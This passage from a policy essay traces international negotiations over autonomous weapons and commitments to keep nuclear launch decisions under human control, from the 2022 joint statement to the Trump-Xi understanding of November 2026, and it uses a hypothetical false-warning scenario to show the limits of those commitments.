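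The report still contains more than the group had previously agreed on. It includes a common description of lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and sets out restrictions on systems that cannot comply. At the preparatory meeting a week later, the US delegation praised the description and the passages on control, and spoke of "the necessity for control and human judgment" in upholding the law. That seems to go further than its 2025 position, but each side can probably read the passage in its own way.

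### November 2026: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, was to make the next decision. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold expected the United States and Russia to push instead for voluntary measures and an extension of the talks without a firm deadline.

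Most governments were ready for negotiations of some kind. On 29 October the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. An "instrument" need not be a treaty, so some of the 163 may have had guidelines in mind. Fewer governments wanted binding rules. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

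*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of the conference. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. He reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, the proposal to negotiate a protocol included alternatives in square brackets, which usually mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" was an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" was an alternative to "protocol".

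On Friday a new draft mentioned a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then gave way in stages, first accepting an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would be a protocol, then giving up that presumption. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.

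Russia still refused. It reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorized him to agree to any negotiations. By half past three both phrases were gone, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

American and Russian responsibility therefore differ. Løvold says both countries chipped away at the text during the week, and he thinks both got the outcome they wanted. But the last objections he reports came from Russia, and he mentions no American objection to the two o'clock version. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted that version if Russia had not objected.

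The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could view it either positively or negatively. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said that states had put the problem off for two more years.

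Nakamitsu has a point, because the previous mandate was only for elements of an instrument, while the new one is for the instrument itself and sets 2028 as the date. That is progress for anyone who would be content with a non-binding code. For anyone who wants a treaty, the campaigners' reading is more convincing, because the parties must again agree by consensus on what the instrument contains and whether it binds them. The United States and Russia can each block agreement at that point, as they could before.

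Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. Bruun and colleagues point to the General Assembly, which can decide by majority, and to the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which willing states concluded outside the UN. The United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties. A treaty made this way could set a standard and bind its members, but the countries whose armies have the most advanced autonomous weapons probably wouldn't join. South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate but warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions.

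### What changed between the two administrations

Both administrations opposed a treaty, relied on existing law and preferred to keep the talks in the CCW. The Trump administration stayed away from the UN's June meeting on military AI but sent a large team of lawyers to Geneva in September. The CCW's consensus rule probably explains the difference, because it makes the forum fairly safe for a government that fears international control.

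The United States supported the UN First Committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but opposed the latest one in 2026. The votes aren't exactly comparable, because the first resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, while the latest called for negotiations.

In 2023 American lawyers wrote detailed limits on autonomous weapons with their allies, but in 2026, if the reports are right, they helped delete safeguards from a text that several of those allies were prepared to accept. The abolition of the bureau probably explains little of this change, since the lawyers who spoke for the United States in Geneva had worked for a different office.

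## Keeping nuclear decisions in human hands

The bureau had a more visible part in a third effort, to get China and Russia to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that promise. The wording is important because the decision to use a nuclear weapon comes near the end of a long series of steps, and AI can affect every step before it.

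### Where AI could enter

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to get warning of an attack and to order the use of nuclear weapons. First, satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and radars track objects in flight. Software could help distinguish a missile from a forest fire or a reflection. Analysts then combine the warning with other intelligence, such as whether the other side's mobile launchers have left their bases. AI could do this faster and with far more data.

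Military staff then advise the leader on the options, and a program could rank these or predict their likely consequences. Communications networks carry the leader's order to the forces, and AI could reroute messages around damaged links or look for intruders. Finally, crews check that the order is genuine and launch. The Soviet Union partly automated this last stage with a system called Perimeter. If nuclear explosions hit the country and contact with the leadership was lost, Perimeter could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker.

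A promise that humans will decide covers the leader's choice and, arguably, the crews. A state could keep that promise and still have machines produce most of the information the leader uses to choose. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* lists several ways this could go wrong, including flawed language models, training data corrupted by an adversary, and new openings for cyberattack. It also warns about the Pentagon's plan to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems. If an adversary attacked a shared network to disrupt a conventional campaign, the victim might conclude that its nuclear arsenal was in danger.

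### A false warning

Suppose two nuclear powers are in a crisis, and one state's satellites detect five bright points over the other's missile fields. The points are sunlight reflecting off high clouds, but a program classifies them as missiles with 99% confidence. Its developers had to train it largely on simulations and test launches because nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack.

A second program combines this alert with reports that the rival's mobile launchers have left their garages. The launchers are on an exercise, but the program raises its estimate of the threat. A third drafts options for the president, including a warning that missiles in the targeted silos will be lost in about twenty minutes. By the time officers have checked the alert and reached the president, perhaps eight minutes remain.

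The president can infer much less from the figure of 99% than it seems. Suppose the program catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, a million days would include about one real attack and a thousand false alarms, so about one alert in a thousand would be real. If a crisis has raised the daily chance of an attack to one in a thousand, the same alert is about as likely to be real as false. The program could show the same score in both cases, so somebody has to judge, within minutes, how likely an attack was before the alert.

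In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false because a real first strike would involve many more missiles and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Radar is a valuable check on satellites because the two fail for different reasons. If a single program processed the data from both, one error in it could make both appear to confirm an attack.

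In the hypothetical case, a human makes the decision, so a state that had promised human control would have kept its word even if the president ordered a launch.

### The wording of 2022 and the dropped clause

The first American, British and French promises covered more than the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three governments said they would "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" extends the commitment to warning, analysis and advice. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, made a similar commitment to keep a human in the loop.

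The commitment is limited, though, because the governments did not say which actions are critical or how much human involvement is enough. An officer who glanced at the satellite alert and passed it on would probably count as involved. The bureau's part in drafting the 2022 texts is unclear from the public record. The posture review was a Pentagon document, and the State Department had a separate bureau for nonproliferation.

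In February 2023, the bureau put the same commitment into the first version of the Declaration. The clause said that states should maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was addressed to all states, although only nine have nuclear weapons. The clause was gone by November, and the final text has no other provision on nuclear weapons.

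The final text does not explain the change. One plausible reason is that the bureau wanted many signatures and the clause required no action from most potential signatories. Countries that reject nuclear weapons, such as Austria, may also have found it awkward to endorse guidance on how to decide to use them. The text that South Korea and its partners presented at the Seoul summit in September 2024 gives the second explanation some support, because it revived the formula but added that this was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

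Dropping the clause left American nuclear policy unchanged, but it meant that the first 47 states to endorse the Declaration made no commitment in it about AI in nuclear decisions, the most dangerous use of military AI. The bureau had to pursue that commitment separately.

### Dean's call and China's answer

At an online briefing on 2 May 2024, Paul Dean, the bureau's deputy head, pointed to the American, British and French commitments to keep nuclear decisions in human hands and said that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. He suggested the P5, the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, as a suitable setting.

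This was a difficult forum, with Russia in the chair. A month earlier his superior, Mallory Stewart, had told Kimball and Giacomo that the United States was pushing for more substance from the group's expert talks. She also said talks with China were hard because Washington, which regards openness about nuclear policy as stabilizing, wanted answers to its questions, while Beijing preferred to discuss a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Stewart asked how such a promise fitted with China's apparent work on launch on warning, the ability to fire before incoming missiles land. That question bears directly on AI, because a state that plans to launch on warning may act on a false warning instead of waiting to see whether missiles land.

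American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but the White House and the State Department's technology envoy, not the bureau, led the American side. In September China declined to endorse the Seoul text. Commentators said the nuclear clause was probably the reason. The Chinese government did not publicly confirm this, and said only that it remained open to working with others.

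Two months later, China accepted a narrower promise. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this statement. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, this was the first such agreement between the two countries and followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

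The Lima wording no longer refers to actions that inform the decision. If China's objection in Seoul was to the nuclear clause, the shorter wording may have made agreement possible. But it may equally have mattered that Xi could agree to it directly with an American president instead of signing a text that other governments had written. The bureau had publicly asked for such a statement six months earlier, but it is not known whether its staff helped prepare the wording. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable promise.

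### The UN vote of November 2025

In October 2025 Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico asked the UN's First Committee to address all nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. In their draft, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints in part, they demand "human control and oversight" over these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. They also encourage governments to study the risks together.

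Klare describes the resolution as the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks. The committee approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from Singapore, points out that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Britain, France and China, which had all endorsed human control in some form by then, opposed the resolution or abstained.

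The American reasons for the vote are only partly on record. Klare attributes it to the same outlook as the American objection to the companion resolution on military AI generally, which seems reasonable. Washington would have had other reasons too. The resolution opens by reaffirming that the elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of nuclear deterrence. It also "demands" control over entire systems, whereas the 2022 promise covered critical actions and left each government to identify them.

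The vote therefore suggests that the nuclear powers want to define human control for themselves. It doesn't show that they want machines to launch their weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted in CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), called the resolution "a major steppingstone" because it directs attention to how AI could cause unintended escalation before anyone decides anything. The Indian think tank ORF is more reserved in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*. It expects rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states to limit what the resolution can achieve. ORF judges the immediate prospects better, since the resolution isn't binding and the governments that operate these systems did not support it.

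### What American law requires

Congress has written part of the promise into law. In April 2023 members of both parties introduced a bill to deny funds for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. The defence act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, contains a milder policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

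These safeguards mostly apply to the last step in the chain, the launch. In the example of the false warning, the statute would require that humans carry out the president's order but would do little about the three programs that led to it. Breaking a statement of policy also carries no penalty.

Biden had gone further in October 2024 with a national security memorandum that, according to GZERO Media, prohibited using AI to get around the existing launch protocols. President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026. The rescission did not by itself allow an automated launch, because other Pentagon rules still govern nuclear launches. But it makes the statute more important, since a president needs Congress to change a law but not to replace a memorandum.

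### The Trump-Xi understanding of November 2026

Before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that they might discuss the Lima understanding in more detail. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

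The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

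Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear strike is a major military action by any ordinary standard, so his description implies a human role in it. The description also covers conventional war, which the Lima sentence did not. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and his first phrase even allows AI to make the decision as long as a person takes part. He did not say what counts as major. A commander who orders an offensive and then lets autonomous drones choose their targets would satisfy both his description and the Pentagon directive.

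China's account is different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article says the two sides agreed on an action plan for their relations, but it reports no agreement on military AI and does not mention AI in connection with nuclear weapons.

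Xi, Trump and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also issued a joint declaration that day, reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI. It would have been an obvious place for the statement Dean had asked for, since both leaders he had in mind took part.

The Shenzhen understanding rests mainly on one American official's account, given by the Treasury secretary in a television interview. He may well have described the conversation accurately, but governments usually put a commitment in writing if they want others to rely on it, as Washington and Beijing did after Lima. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

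### What the promise is worth

Read strictly, the Lima sentence rules out a system that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons. It permits AI in warning, analysis, advice and communications, and American commanders want it for these tasks. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decisions on nuclear forces but must never make them. The 2022 formula is stricter because it also requires people at the critical earlier steps, but even that would not have stopped the false warning above.

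Nobody outside a government can check whether it keeps such a promise. An inspector would have to examine the software in warning and launch systems, and no nuclear power would allow this because the inspector might find weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. The government could also change the software after the inspection. An officer's presence at a console proves little if the officer always approves the computer's recommendation. Stewart wanted treaties to wait until states could verify them, so by her own standard this commitment had to remain a political one.

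Leaders arguably give up little by making this promise, since they have a strong interest in keeping the most consequential decision they will ever face and few would hand it to a program anyway. That also makes the promise more believable than most that can't be verified. The exception is a government that fears an enemy could kill its leaders in a first strike, which was the reason for Perimeter. Such a government has a motive to automate, so its promise would matter most, which makes Russia's apparent silence more troubling than China's hesitation.

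There is still a case for making the promise. A state that believes its rival is automating may feel pressure to do the same, and public statements can ease that pressure a little. They also give officers and engineers something to cite when they object to a design, and diplomats a basis for more specific questions, such as whether a person checks the satellite data before an alert goes out or whether the radar check is independent. Britain, France and the United States could answer some of those questions without revealing secrets. Their 2022 wording already commits them to human involvement at the warning stage.

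A working line to the rival's capital would help the president with eight minutes left more than any declaration would. The September agreement on crisis communications is therefore at least as relevant to nuclear safety as the statement in Shenzhen, as long as the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.
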